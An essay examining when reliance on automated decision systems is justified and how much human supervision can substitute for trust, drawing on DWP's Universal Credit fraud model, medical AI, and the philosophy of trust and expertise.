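# When reliance on automated systems is justified, and how far supervision can replace trust

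## Reliance, trust and supervision

Automated systems now decide, or help decide, who receives a benefit, who gets a loan and what a doctor looks for in a scan. The people who depend on those decisions can rarely check them in full. People have always depended on doctors, pilots and accountants in the same way, so the question of when such dependence is reasonable is much older than computers. Philosophers have treated it as a question about trust and evidence, and economists as one about the cost of checking. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have measured how well people supervising a machine catch its mistakes.

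The advance on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, is an ordinary case of reliance on an automated system. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment may ask for an advance of up to the estimated amount of that payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning classifier, trained on the outcomes of past advances, to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent. An employee reviews the evidence for each high-risk request and approves or declines it. If no fraud control flags a request, the department pays automatically. These details come from DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a December 2025 entry in the British government's register of algorithmic tools.

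The claimant knows that she asked for money and whether she received it. DWP's general privacy policy states that the department may use her data to detect fraud, and mentions artificial intelligence as one method. If the model flags her request and an official approves it, the median wait is one day longer. If the official declines it, she can appeal as she could any other refusal.

The official reviews the file without seeing the model's score. DWP does not tell her that the model made the referral, and it mixes randomly chosen control cases into her queue, to guard against human bias. She therefore cannot defer to the score, but she also cannot tell the claimant why she received the file.

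Managers see an automated system's results as rates across many cases. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment* (2025), the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection in the year to March 2025. It flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, though officials then refused the flagged requests of both groups at equivalent rates. For some age groups, it flagged more people and was correct less often, and the department decided to retrain it. Age was the only one of the nine characteristics protected by equality law for which DWP had enough data. The assessment counts a flag as correct if an official refused the request, so its figures include any mistakes the officials made.

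The managers do not know precisely how much fraud goes undetected either. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to MPs, Schofield (2025), the department's most senior civil servant, concedes that DWP has no formal random enquiry programme to measure the share of fraudulent requests. It instead infers a range from wider statistics, between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25, on advances worth £0.8 billion. Over three years officials refused about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which saved less than £5 million. The public knows even less, because DWP withholds the model's design, its training data and how often the department uses it. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that obtained internal documents, puts the volume at almost a million claims a year in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*.

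Each of these people acts on incomplete information. The claimant plans her rent around the decision, the official works through a queue she did not choose, and the manager keeps the model running.

### What the terms mean

To rely on a person or thing is to act on the supposition that it will do what is needed. This definition follows the philosopher Richard Holton. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, he holds that relying on something to happen means planning around the supposition that it will. People can rely on a thing while doubting it, and they can rely on things that have no mind, such as an alarm clock.

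Trust here means relying on something while checking it little or not at all. A manager who audits a model every week may rely on it just as heavily as one who never checks it, but she trusts it less. We can therefore ask whether checking could replace trust without changing how much people rely on the system. Philosophers dispute this definition. Most hold that trust is reliance plus some further factor, which may rule out trusting machines. *Keep Trusting*, an article on trust in AI, points out that everyday speech hardly distinguishes trust from reliance.

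The link between trust and not checking is less controversial, at least in extreme cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of someone who trusts a driver to go straight home after work, then secretly follows the car the whole way. That person no longer seems to trust the driver. But a parent who buys extra insurance before lending a teenager the car still trusts the teenager. Insurance reduces the loss without anyone having to check on the driver. A right of appeal also limits the damage from a wrong refusal, even if nobody is watching the model.

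Trustworthiness is the set of properties that make trusting a person or system appropriate. People can trust a system that lacks these properties, or distrust one that has them. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness, and both from how people behave. It cites a cross-cultural preprint in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but changed their judgements about equally after advice from either. A questionnaire would have missed this, which is a reason to define trust by what people do. The DWP official is an extreme case, because she relies on the model without knowing that it is the source of a referral, and so can hardly hold an attitude towards that source.

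Supervision is any checking of a system's work by someone able to correct or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when action is needed, and warns that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm but without the means to do so. A campaigner who studies leaked figures is monitoring, but she is not a supervisor because she cannot stop a payment. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports a stricter account, on which an overseer is effective only if she has causal power, epistemic access (roughly, she can know what she needs to know), self-control and fitting intentions. The DWP official has causal power, but the department deliberately gave her good access for judging the claim and poor access for judging the model. The people who compare the model's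 referrals with the control group supervise the model as a whole.

### Before, during and after

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human involvement by what people can still change. Before a system runs, people can set limits on what it may do and revise them later based on experience. While it runs, they can stop or alter a particular decision. Afterwards, they can only influence future decisions, for instance by adjusting or retraining the system.

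Which of these applies depends on whether the decision has taken effect, not on clock time. If an office holds a week's decisions until somebody has reviewed the batch, the supervision still happens "during" the decision, because no decision has yet taken effect. A single car can combine different timings. It may wait for the driver to confirm a lane change, and choose a route by itself while leaving her free to override it. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, so people have to control it in advance, through settings such as the trigger's sensitivity.

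The lane change and the route also differ in whether the system needs a person's approval to proceed. Baum and Laux call a person a gate when no decision can be made without her, and a switch when the system proceeds by default but she can intervene. The difference is easy to miss on a well-known scale of levels of automation, where a computer that acts if the human approves is only one step below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto. That step is large because if an inattentive supervisor does nothing, the first computer waits and the second goes ahead.

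DWP describes its human decision-maker as the "ultimate safeguard" and states that there is always a human decision. This is true of the requests that the model refers, since the model alone cannot refuse anyone. But when no control flags a request, the department pays without a human decision. A person can therefore prevent a wrongful refusal, but does not review a fraudulent request that goes unflagged.

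Supervision also varies in how many decisions are checked. Per-decision review means a person examines each decision before it takes effect. DWP once came close to this when it required every Universal Credit claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment, where staff verified their circumstances before paying an advance. Sampling means checking a chosen or random part of the decisions and drawing conclusions about the rest. Per-decision review can catch an error before it affects the claimant. A sample drawn after payment is too late for that, but it can show how often errors occur and so lead to a repair. The way cases are selected also matters. The requests that the model flags are a poor guide to those it does not flag, so a random control group is worth having even though most of its cases will be less suspicious.

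Large organisations usually need several kinds of supervision at once. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital where an AI tool examines head scans for bleeding, marks suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist reads each scan and corrects the report for that patient. A senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, the gradual decline of a model's performance over time. A compliance officer may use patient reports to order retraining. The radiologist is unlikely to notice drift from one scan, and the safety officer, who works from figures collected over days or weeks, would act too late to help a patient whose scan the tool misread. Specialists drew up this framework after a seminar. Its division of labour is plausible, but that isn't evidence that the layers catch errors.

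### Taddeo's statement of the problem

In *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly*, the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo (2017) starts from the idea that trust saves effort in two ways. If Alice tells Bob that the grocery shop is closed and he trusts her, he doesn't walk there to check or ask how she knows. Taddeo calls this delegation without supervision and takes it to be the distinguishing feature of trust. Societies need a great deal of it. If nobody trusted doctors, teachers or drivers, people would spend much of their time supervising how others did their jobs, leaving less time for their own.

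She then applies the point to machines. Supervising each run of a machine-learning algorithm would take so much time and money that using the algorithm would become unfeasible. But people now delegate hiring, parole and diagnosis to these systems, and she argues that a complete lack of supervision in such important tasks may endanger safety, security and rights. Her example is COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending.

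The essay is a few pages long and gives no figures for its claim about feasibility, which covers two different situations. With emergency braking, reviewing each decision is impossible because no human is fast enough. With benefit advances it is possible, since DWP used to see every claimant in person. The department rules out doing nothing about fraud, but it now also rejects checking everyone, because that would be inefficient for the department and burdensome for honest claimants, and both of those obstacles can change.

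Taddeo argues against supervising every run and against supervising none, and both arguments are compatible with any amount in between. Her own remedy falls within that range. She recommends norms that require openness about how organisations deploy these systems, meaningful human oversight in fields such as security and defence, and rules on who is liable. The "correct" trust she recommends therefore includes some supervision, which fits a little awkwardly with a definition of trust as delegation *without* supervision, unless trust is a matter of degree.

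Taddeo most wants to avoid a habit she calls "trust and forget". When a digital system works well enough to blend into its surroundings, people stop noticing that they depend on it until something goes badly wrong. They may have had excellent reasons for relying on the system when it was new, but nobody checks whether those reasons still hold, and people gradually lose control over it. Taddeo asserts that such trust is widespread and that people seldom reassess it, but COMPAS is her only example, so the essay is better read as a description of the danger than as a measure of it.

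Reminders might help, such as the pop-up messages Taddeo mentions, which alert users that an algorithm chose their search results from their profile or that an algorithm's output may not be objective. She doubts they are enough, partly because each one addresses a single technology in a single setting, and partly because what counts as correct trust depends on what sort of society people want. The first reason is more persuasive, since the second would not stop a good reminder from working. In 2019 she and two co-authors made a similar criticism of technical standards for AI in cybersecurity. Standards that assume a system will perform as expected without any monitoring or control could expose its users to new forms of attack, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New approach needed for defining AI standards in cybersecurity say Oxford academics* (2019).

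### Two questions

Taddeo's problem contains two questions that are easy to confuse: what justifies relying on a system, and how much of that justification supervision can provide. Tests before deployment might justify reliance, as might a long record of good performance, the word of someone competent, or the knowledge that somebody will have to answer for mistakes. Supervision is another source of justification, and some of the others may be hard to have without it.

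The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified when it is rational, for example because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the trusted party really is trustworthy. A person can therefore have excellent evidence and still be let down. Supervision can improve either the outcome or the evidence. An official who stops a bad payment improves the outcome regardless of how good the model is. A comparison with randomly chosen cases improves the evidence about the model but does not change past payments.

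Evidence of this kind does not automatically reach the people who need it. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a public body that protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain, looked into whether DWP's model discriminates by nationality. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) reports that DWP showed IMA staff classified material, partly during a visit, which assured them that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and that effective safeguards are in place. They are not allowed to publish what they saw. A model that leaves out nationality can also still flag foreigners more often, and according to DWP's own figures, this one did in 2024–25. A Polish claimant cannot inspect the classified material herself, so as far as that material goes, she is justified in relying on the model only to the extent that she has good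 grounds for believing the IMA.

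## Why people depend on experts and machines they cannot check

The Polish claimant who has to take the IMA's word for what it saw inside DWP is in a common position. Most of what people believe about medicine, engineering or law comes from others whose evidence they have never seen and often could not follow. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig asked whether such beliefs can be rational. He gave examples of his own, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to gather it for all of them.

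### Hardwig's argument

According to Hardwig, a layperson can rationally believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if she has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. For example, a doctor may have evidence that a patient's irregular heartbeat is of a particular kind. The patient lacks that evidence, but she has good reasons to think the doctor has it, because she knows he has made the kind of long, systematic inquiry that would produce it.

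Hardwig then supposes that B has not done the research, could not do it, cannot judge its merits and may not even understand it. He still thinks B's belief is justified. His main reason is that more is known in any complex culture than one person could learn, so if second-hand beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more. This is a good reason to think that *some* second-hand beliefs are rational, but it does not establish whether a particular patient's reasons for believing her doctor are good enough.

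Hardwig also claims that B's reasons are not evidence for p, because they show only that A knows what he is talking about, and learning this does not strengthen the case for p. Philosophers have since moved away from this claim. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, attributes it to an unnecessarily narrow notion of evidence, since a reliable person's word is evidence in a good sense. The rest of Hardwig's argument does not depend on the claim. B's reasons still depend on A's, so a chain of people who each rely on the next must end with somebody who has direct evidence for p.

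Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 particle-physics paper with 99 authors. One of them, William Bugg, told him that building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and that about 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places searched millions of photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Even a physicist with enough knowledge and a long enough life would have had no reason to do the work alone, because Bugg expected another group to have a better technique within three years.

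If anyone knows what that paper reports, then either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows what the paper reports. Hardwig leaves the choice to the reader.

He traces the advice to think for oneself to Kant and regards it as a romantic ideal. A talented person could study enough to stop depending on any given expert, but someone who tried this on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A patient who reads up on her condition and makes her own diagnosis is therefore less rational than one who defers to her doctor. A patient can ask other doctors about her own, but then she relies on several doctors instead of one. She can also raise objections, but only someone with a doctor's training can judge whether they are good, and she may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems right to her.

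Hardwig accepts that a layperson may refuse to defer if she has reason to think that the expert is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter less between experts, who can test one another's arguments. If the experts disagree and the layperson cannot rank them, she should suspend belief or admit that she has no rational basis for choosing. Worsnip reports a further objection from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, that it would be odd if a listener had to ignore her own judgement even when an expert says something obviously absurd. He thinks this objection is stronger against deferring to a single expert than to a broad consensus. The case for complete deference is therefore strongest where the experts agree and the layperson cannot follow the evidence at all.

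In a second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that the chain rests on the experts' character. An expert's word is worth having only if he is honest, competent and careful, and knows the limits of his own knowledge. In the earlier paper, Hardwig had noted that fraud horrifies scientists because it reminds them how much unverified work their own depends on. A layperson can seldom examine an expert's character any better than his evidence, and Hardwig describes the resulting trust as partly blind. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, takes this to mean that people who trust the right experts gain knowledge but are lucky to have chosen them.

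### Trust in whole systems

Hardwig explains when it is rational to believe an expert. He says less about people who rely on experts without ever weighing their credentials.

In *Trust* (1968), the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann started from the fact that the future could turn out in more ways than anyone can consider, partly because other people are free to act as they like. To trust someone is to act as though some of those possibilities will not happen. Trust therefore reduces complexity, and it allows people to act on incomplete information.

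Luhmann's account explains why distrust is not a safe default. Like trust, distrust simplifies the world, but it is more burdensome. Someone who distrusts all doctors still has to decide what to do about a lump in her neck, and she will rely more heavily on the few sources she accepts. Luhmann also distinguished trust in persons from trust in systems such as money. A shopkeeper who accepts a banknote knows nobody at the central bank and could not audit it. He trusts, among other things, that the bank's internal controls work, so supervision by insiders can support trust among people who cannot supervise the system themselves. But Luhmann describes what trust does for people, which does not show that it is justified, since a mistaken belief can simplify life as well as a true one can.

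In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), the British sociologist Anthony Giddens used "expert systems" to mean the organised technical and professional knowledge that shapes people's surroundings, not the computer programs of the same name. Someone who climbs the stairs at home relies on architects and builders she has never met. Unlike Hardwig's layperson, who believes an expert's claim, she need not have any beliefs about load-bearing walls. She relies on the builders' knowledge simply by climbing, which is closer to how people depend on machines.

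Giddens also explains why people's trust in a system may have little to do with how reliable it is. They meet such systems at "access points", such as a doctor's surgery or an aircraft cabin, where somebody represents the system. He suggests that the cabin crew's relaxed manner probably reassures passengers as much as safety statistics, although the crew did not design the aircraft. The face-to-face appointment that DWP once required before paying an advance was also an access point. Claimants whom the department now pays automatically have no such meeting, so they cannot form an impression of the system from the people who run it. This may be a small loss, because an official's politeness is poor evidence that the procedure is good.

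### How a novice can choose between experts

A layperson who cannot assess an expert's reasons may still be able to assess the expert. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proposed five kinds of evidence a novice can use when experts disagree. Suppose a woman wants to buy a house by the sea, and one scientist predicts that the sea will rise while another denies it. She can watch them argue and see who answers the other's points better. She can find out how many other experts agree with each. She can look at how people qualified to judge experts have rated the two, for instance by awarding degrees. She can also check whether either has an interest in the outcome and how their past predictions turned out.

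According to the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Goldman considered past success the most promising of these. A novice can often recognise success in a field she does not understand. She may not follow a mechanic's diagnosis, but she can tell whether the car starts after the repair.

Levy objects that applying these tests properly takes the very expertise that the novice lacks. He expects a well-prepared advocate for industry to come across better than a genuine expert who debates badly. Agreement between experts is good evidence only to the extent that they reached their views independently. But scientists routinely defer to each other, and only someone who knows a field can tell healthy deference from groupthink. Credentials are not decisive either, since Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported the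 campaign against climate science. Climate sceptics have financial interests, but they reply that climate scientists depend on grants, and a novice cannot easily judge which causes more bias.

Even past success can mislead. Levy points out that if new brake pads work well, this shows that the mechanic can fit them, not that the old ones needed replacing. DWP's figures for its fraud model have a similar weakness, because an official's refusal does not show that the claimant was dishonest.

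Levy sees some use in the five tests, but thinks people apply them to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust the researchers they employ and the journals those researchers publish in. Someone who started by trusting the wrong institutions can check credentials and funding just as carefully and be misled further.

Most of Levy's examples are long-running public disputes, and in some of them one side pays to keep the dispute going. He says that disputes tend not to last when the record is easy to read, so his pessimism is better supported for climate change than for the choice of a mechanic. Worsnip describes a dilemma for hard cases. If an expert is anyone publicly recognised as one, experts are easy to find but may not deserve deference, while if an expert is someone who is actually reliable, they deserve deference but are hard to find. He tentatively suggests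 treating recognised experts as experts unless there are strong reasons to think them unreliable, which again starts by trusting whoever grants the recognition.

For this reason, Levy would put less effort into teaching novices to choose experts and more into making the signs they use more reliable. He compares this to the rise of trade associations and regulation once buyers could no longer know sellers personally. On this approach, a novice's trust is only as good as the institutions that check experts for her.

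### Delegation and autonomy

Nguyen, in *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*, argues that delegating to experts can itself be a way of thinking for oneself. He is replying to the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who holds that specialists can no longer follow one another's reasoning. For example, the argument for using a certain kind of shielding in a nuclear reactor may start in particle physics, pass through chemistry and end in engineering, so nobody can check all of it.

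Nguyen accepts this picture and concludes that autonomy comes in several kinds, which can conflict. Direct autonomy means understanding the reasons for oneself. Delegational autonomy means using one's own reasons to choose whom to rely on, while taking responsibility for the whole. He relies on his accountant because the accountant does not think as he does. The opposite of delegational autonomy is servility, which means accepting every claim to authority at face value.

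This kind of delegation needs reasons, and Nguyen finds some in what he calls litmus tests, which are results that an outsider can judge. Anyone can test a self-proclaimed expert axe-thrower by handing over an axe and pointing to a target. People outside aeronautical engineering can't assess an engineer's calculations, but they can see that planes rarely crash. This gives them a reason to trust the field as a whole, and then the people it certifies. Trust can also pass from one field to another. If nuclear engineers rely on theoretical physics and their reactors work, an outsider has some reason to trust the physicists. If every field that relies on a theory begins to fail its tests, an outsider can stop trusting the theory without ever having understood it.

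Litmus tests also weaken Levy's conclusion somewhat, because a person can see that planes stay up without first trusting a university. But some fields have no such test and no link to a field that has one. Nguyen calls these cognitive islands, and his most likely examples are morality and art. In these fields only an expert can recognise another expert, so a person with bad judgement will choose advisers who make it worse. He adds that finance was close to being a cognitive island for a while before the mortgage crash, because its tests were so hard for outsiders to read.

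Benefit decisions are less isolated than that, but their failures are not as visible as a plane crash. When a claimant is wrongly refused, she knows she was honest, but the public doesn't. Even DWP doesn't see the fraud it fails to detect. A system can therefore run for years without producing results that the people who depend on it can use to judge it.

Nguyen is also sceptical of transparency as a remedy. He imagines a new blood test for dopamine. Its inventors could teach every hospital the whole method and let the staff carry it out, but the staff would not know what could go wrong at each step. Or a laboratory could accept samples taken in a prescribed way and return one number with a list of warnings, so that the staff could make mistakes only in taking the sample and using the result. Developers sometimes go further and build the test into a machine that hospitals can buy. For Nguyen,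 closing off the details gives people another kind of autonomy, because it frees them to manage how the parts of a large system fit together. If he is right, the fact that users can't see inside a device is not by itself a reason against relying on it. But specialists understand each step of his blood test, even if the hospital doesn't.

### When the expert is a machine

Hardwig's formula does not fit a machine-learning model very well, because a program that classifies photographs of the eye has made no inquiry and has no reasons in his sense. The formula can instead be applied to the program's developers, so that the patient has good reasons to believe that the developers have good reasons to believe that the program is usually right. This chain can be sound, but the developers' evidence is about how often their program is wrong, and they may never have seen this patient's eye, whereas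 Hardwig's doctor has evidence about the particular patient's heart.

*When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026), a conceptual paper by an ophthalmologist and an education researcher, sets out three differences between depending on a colleague and depending on a diagnostic program. It presents no new data. Its main case is retinal screening, chosen because the evidence in favour of the machines is unusually good there. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised one such system, IDx-DR, to examine retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reviewing the images.

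Hanhart and Zohar first consider the objection that human experts are opaque too. A radiologist who recognises a tumour at a glance, for example, often cannot say how she did it. They report that the education researchers Margaret Bearman and Rola Ajjawi conclude from this that students should learn to work with opaque judgements instead of trying to see inside the black box. Hanhart and Zohar agree that human expertise is opaque, but deny that this puts a program on a par with a colleague in medical diagnosis.

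#### Questioning and accountability

A doctor can ask a colleague why he reached a conclusion, argue with him and hold him responsible, but she cannot do this with a program. As evidence, Hanhart and Zohar cite a study in which Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues observed radiologists using AI tools in three departments of a teaching hospital. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' own readings. Only the radiologists in one department worked out how the two were related. Those in the other two departments accepted the tool's result without scrutiny or dismissed it.

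The study only partly supports the point about questioning. The successful department read chest CT scans, where radiologists could scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare earlier scans. A single hand X-ray offered almost none of these checks. The successful radiologists had more to check the machine's answers against, but the answers themselves were no better. How much a doctor can check in this way depends on the task, and would also matter if the opinion came from a colleague.

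A fellow doctor can learn a great deal by questioning the expert, but Hardwig's layperson learns much less, because she has to rely on the expert to judge whether her objection is any good. Some machines, such as language models, can answer questions and defend their conclusions at length, but Levy's warning about smooth debaters applies to them too.

The point about accountability is stronger. Hardwig argues that dependence on experts rests on their character, and Hanhart and Zohar add that it also rests on their belonging to a profession that punishes incompetence. A program has no character and nothing to lose. Its developers and the hospital that bought it can answer for its general quality, but none of them judged the individual patient's case. The doctor who signs the report is responsible for a conclusion that she only partly reached herself. Even a radiologist who can't explain her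 own judgement differs from the program, because she can be held accountable for that judgement.

#### Errors that fall on whole groups

Hanhart and Zohar consider a radiologist's mistakes, which come from her own tiredness and blind spots, to be largely unrelated from one patient to the next. A program's mistakes, by contrast, fall on the kinds of patients who were rare in its training data, and recur wherever it is used. Hanhart and Zohar's two examples are a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of bias in an algorithm that guided the care of millions of people, and the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used and which missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis when outside researchers tested it. The sepsis figure shows that many hospitals had installed a weak model, but it does not by itself show that the errors fell on particular groups.

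Doctors can also share mistakes, because they learn from the same textbooks. Programs that learn from cases labelled by human experts may inherit the experts' shared mistakes. But using copies of the same program makes the problem worse, and it weakens one of Goldman's tests, which is whether other experts agree. A patient who takes her scan to a doctor at a second hospital gets an opinion that is at least partly independent, but if both hospitals run the same program on the same image, the second result adds nothing.

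One advantage of a shared fault is that a single repair can remove it everywhere. But someone has to find the fault first, and a doctor who sees one patient at a time is unlikely to notice the pattern. According to Hanhart and Zohar, the diagnostic systems they discuss do not change after the regulator clears them, so a doctor who overrules one changes only that decision unless the hospital has set up a way to report the disagreement.

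#### Evidence about a population

A program's accuracy is measured across many people, while a doctor must decide about one. The accuracy figures can make it more or less probable that the program has classified her patient correctly, although, as Hanhart and Zohar say, they entail nothing about whether it has. In its main trial, IDx-DR detected 87.2 percent of cases of disease and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of people without it. If those rates hold in a clinic where 5 percent of patients have the disease, a negative result lowers a patient's chance of having it to about 0.7 percent. In a clinic where 25 percent have it, the same result lowers the chance to about 4.5 percent. A doctor can therefore learn a good deal about her patient from the figures, provided that she knows what population the patient belongs to.

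People's confidence in a human expert often rests on a general record too. But a colleague who has examined the patient can notice something unusual and say that the case is beyond him. Hardwig counted this kind of self-knowledge among the qualities that make an expert worth believing. Programs can have a limited version of it. IDx-DR, for example, has minimum standards for image quality. However, Hanhart and Zohar point out that a model can report a probability of 0.94 while being systematically wrong about a certain group of patients or a certain make of camera. Such a confidence score looks like a colleague's assurance, but the doctor cannot tell from it whether the program has handled this kind of case before.

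Doctors also have less choice about depending on a program than on a colleague. They usually consult a colleague when in doubt, whereas the program gives its opinion on every case, often before the doctor has formed her own. Nguyen's delegational autonomy belongs to the person who decides whom to rely on, who in this case is usually the buyer of the system. Hanhart and Zohar therefore want hospitals to ask, before they buy, what a doctor can do when she doubts a particular result.

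## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

A doctor who doubts a diagnostic program's result cannot demand its reasons or hold it responsible if it is wrong. Many philosophers conclude that she can only rely on the program, not trust it, however accurate it is. They think trust involves more than reliance with little or no checking. If that is all trust is, they are wrong, because she can stop checking the program whenever she likes.

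The dispute is partly about the word "trustworthy", but governments have adopted that word. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI published guidelines for "trustworthy AI", which inspired the Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, called the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense". The dispute also bears on who should answer for a machine's mistakes.

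### Reliance plus something more

The modern debate starts from a 1986 article by the philosopher Annette Baier, who distinguished trust from mere reliance. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, illustrates her distinction with a lecturer whose colleague walks past his door every day at five minutes to noon, which he starts to treat as his cue to go and teach. If she does not come past one day, he may be disappointed, but he has no complaint against her. If she had promised to knock and then failed to, he would feel betrayed. He misses the start of his class either way, and he may have been equally confident in both cases, but only the promise entitled him to expect her to knock.

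Most philosophers since Baier have taken the possibility of betrayal as the sign of trust and tried to say what a person must think of someone to feel betrayed by her. Baier's answer was that he must think she has goodwill toward him. A lecturer who trusts a colleague to knock, for example, expects the knock because he thinks the colleague wishes him well. Onora O'Neill objected that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting goodwill. Karen Jones later replaced goodwill with responsiveness. On her account, when someone counts on a trustworthy person to do something, she treats that as a reason to do it.

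The political scientist Russell Hardin described trust as "encapsulated interest". One person trusts another because she believes it is in his own interest to take hers seriously, usually because he wants their relationship to continue. A shopkeeper who depends on regular customers can be trustworthy in this sense even if he dislikes them. However, this account may be too broad. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, repeats Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They may find him reliable, but Potter denies that he is trustworthy. Hardin could reply that this employer cares about the courts and not about his relationship with his staff. The women can rely on him only while the threat lasts, so supervision gives them a reason to rely on him without making him trustworthy.

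Katherine Hawley based her account of trust on commitment. To trust someone is to believe she has a commitment to do something and to rely on her to fulfil it, whatever her motive. Viehoff (2023) explains in *Making Trust Safe for AI?* that, for Hawley, a person distrusts someone who has a commitment if he declines to rely on her to meet it. The lecturer's colleague committed herself to knocking but never to walking past his door, so he neither trusts nor distrusts her to walk past.

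### The case against trusting machines

Zanotti and colleagues set out an argument that many critics of "trustworthy AI" share. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, has goodwill or respects moral obligations to the person who trusts it. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations, so they cannot be trustworthy. On this view they cannot be untrustworthy either, because neither term applies to programs.

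Ryan reaches the same conclusion by listing five features of trust between people. The truster is confident that the other person will do something, believes him competent to do it and is vulnerable if he doesn't. She may also feel betrayed if he fails, and she has some view of his motives. Machines can meet the first three conditions. A passenger can be confident in a self-driving car, the car may well be competent, and a crash would hurt her. But when a computer won't start or a lift is out of order, the right response is disappointment rather than a sense of betrayal, and a program isn't motivated by the fact that somebody is counting on it.

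Some theorists treat trust as a rational prediction of what someone will do, leaving out motive and betrayal. Ryan replies that this describes reliance, not trust. Following O'Neill, he argues that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but may trust that person more or less than the person's past conduct supports. For example, former enemies who sign a peace treaty have to trust each other despite a bad record.

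Ryan also considers accounts on which people expect the trusted party to do what it *ought* to do. To be trusted in this sense, a party must be answerable, meaning that it understands what others expect of it and can fittingly be blamed if it fails them. It must also be free to break trust for a good reason. For example, a man who has promised to keep a friend's secret should call the police if the secret is that the friend has kidnapped a politician, even though the friend may feel betrayed. Ryan thinks that existing AI cannot bear this kind of moral responsibility, so it cannot be trusted in this sense, however well it performs.

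The philosopher Pepijn Al, in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, argues from the purpose of trust. When someone tells a friend that she is counting on him to keep a secret, she gives him an extra reason to keep it, so her trust makes her a little less vulnerable. Trusting a car does not make it less likely to break down, and YouTube's algorithm won't recommend better videos to a user who trusts it. Al accepts that animals and institutions can be trustworthy if they respond to trust. He also accepts the awkward consequence that a hospital whose staff were indifferent to their patients' trust would not be trustworthy even if it delivered perfect care. A patient might still sensibly choose that hospital over a more caring one that made mistakes, so trustworthiness in Al's sense is not always what she most needs to know about.

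#### Who takes the blame

The critics' main practical worry is that talk of trusting machines shifts responsibility away from people. If a machine can deserve trust, a company can more easily suggest that the machine, not the company, let users down. Pepijn Al points out that blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn is useless, while blaming its developers may change what they do. Viehoff says that Al and Joshua Hatherley, who has written on the limits of trust in medical AI, also worry that such talk makes people think well of AI products and dulls healthy doubts about their safety. Joanna Bryson has similarly argued that it draws attention away from monitoring and regulation, which would make trust unnecessary.

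Ryan argues, against Andreas Matthias, that developers are responsible for what their machines do. Matthias held that when a machine learns from experience, nobody has enough control over its actions to be fairly held responsible for them. Ryan answers that companies have a duty to ensure their products do no harm, and that making a product more autonomous does not remove this duty. He writes that makers of self-driving cars were already acknowledging responsibility and testing carefully. If they could blame the car's software for a crash, they would probably do so and release cars sooner, which would reduce safety. He takes the same view of large systems that combine people and programs. A buyer on eBay relies on its algorithms, but she can trust only the company and the people who run it.

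This is a good argument for holding companies responsible, but it does not depend on any definition of trust. A court can hold a manufacturer liable for faulty brakes whether drivers say they trusted the brakes or relied on them. The claim that the word "trust" misleads people does depend on the choice of word, but there is little evidence about it. Viehoff cites work by Malle and Ullman in which people who thought AI could be trustworthy were no more likely to give it full moral responsibility. He also cites an experiment in which young adults were more likely than older people to attribute agency and responsibility to technology that seemed autonomous. If that difference reflects generation rather than age, the critics' worry may become more serious with time.

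### Trust without motives

The opposing accounts keep the idea that trust goes beyond reliance, but look for the difference in how the truster behaves or thinks. *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019) bases the difference on control, its term for gathering or processing further information about whether the trusted party can do the job. Someone has *simple trust* if she is willing to rely on a person or thing and plans to do so without control. She need not have any belief about its merits. Small children trust adults this way, as does a tourist who follows a stranger's hand gestures to her hotel.

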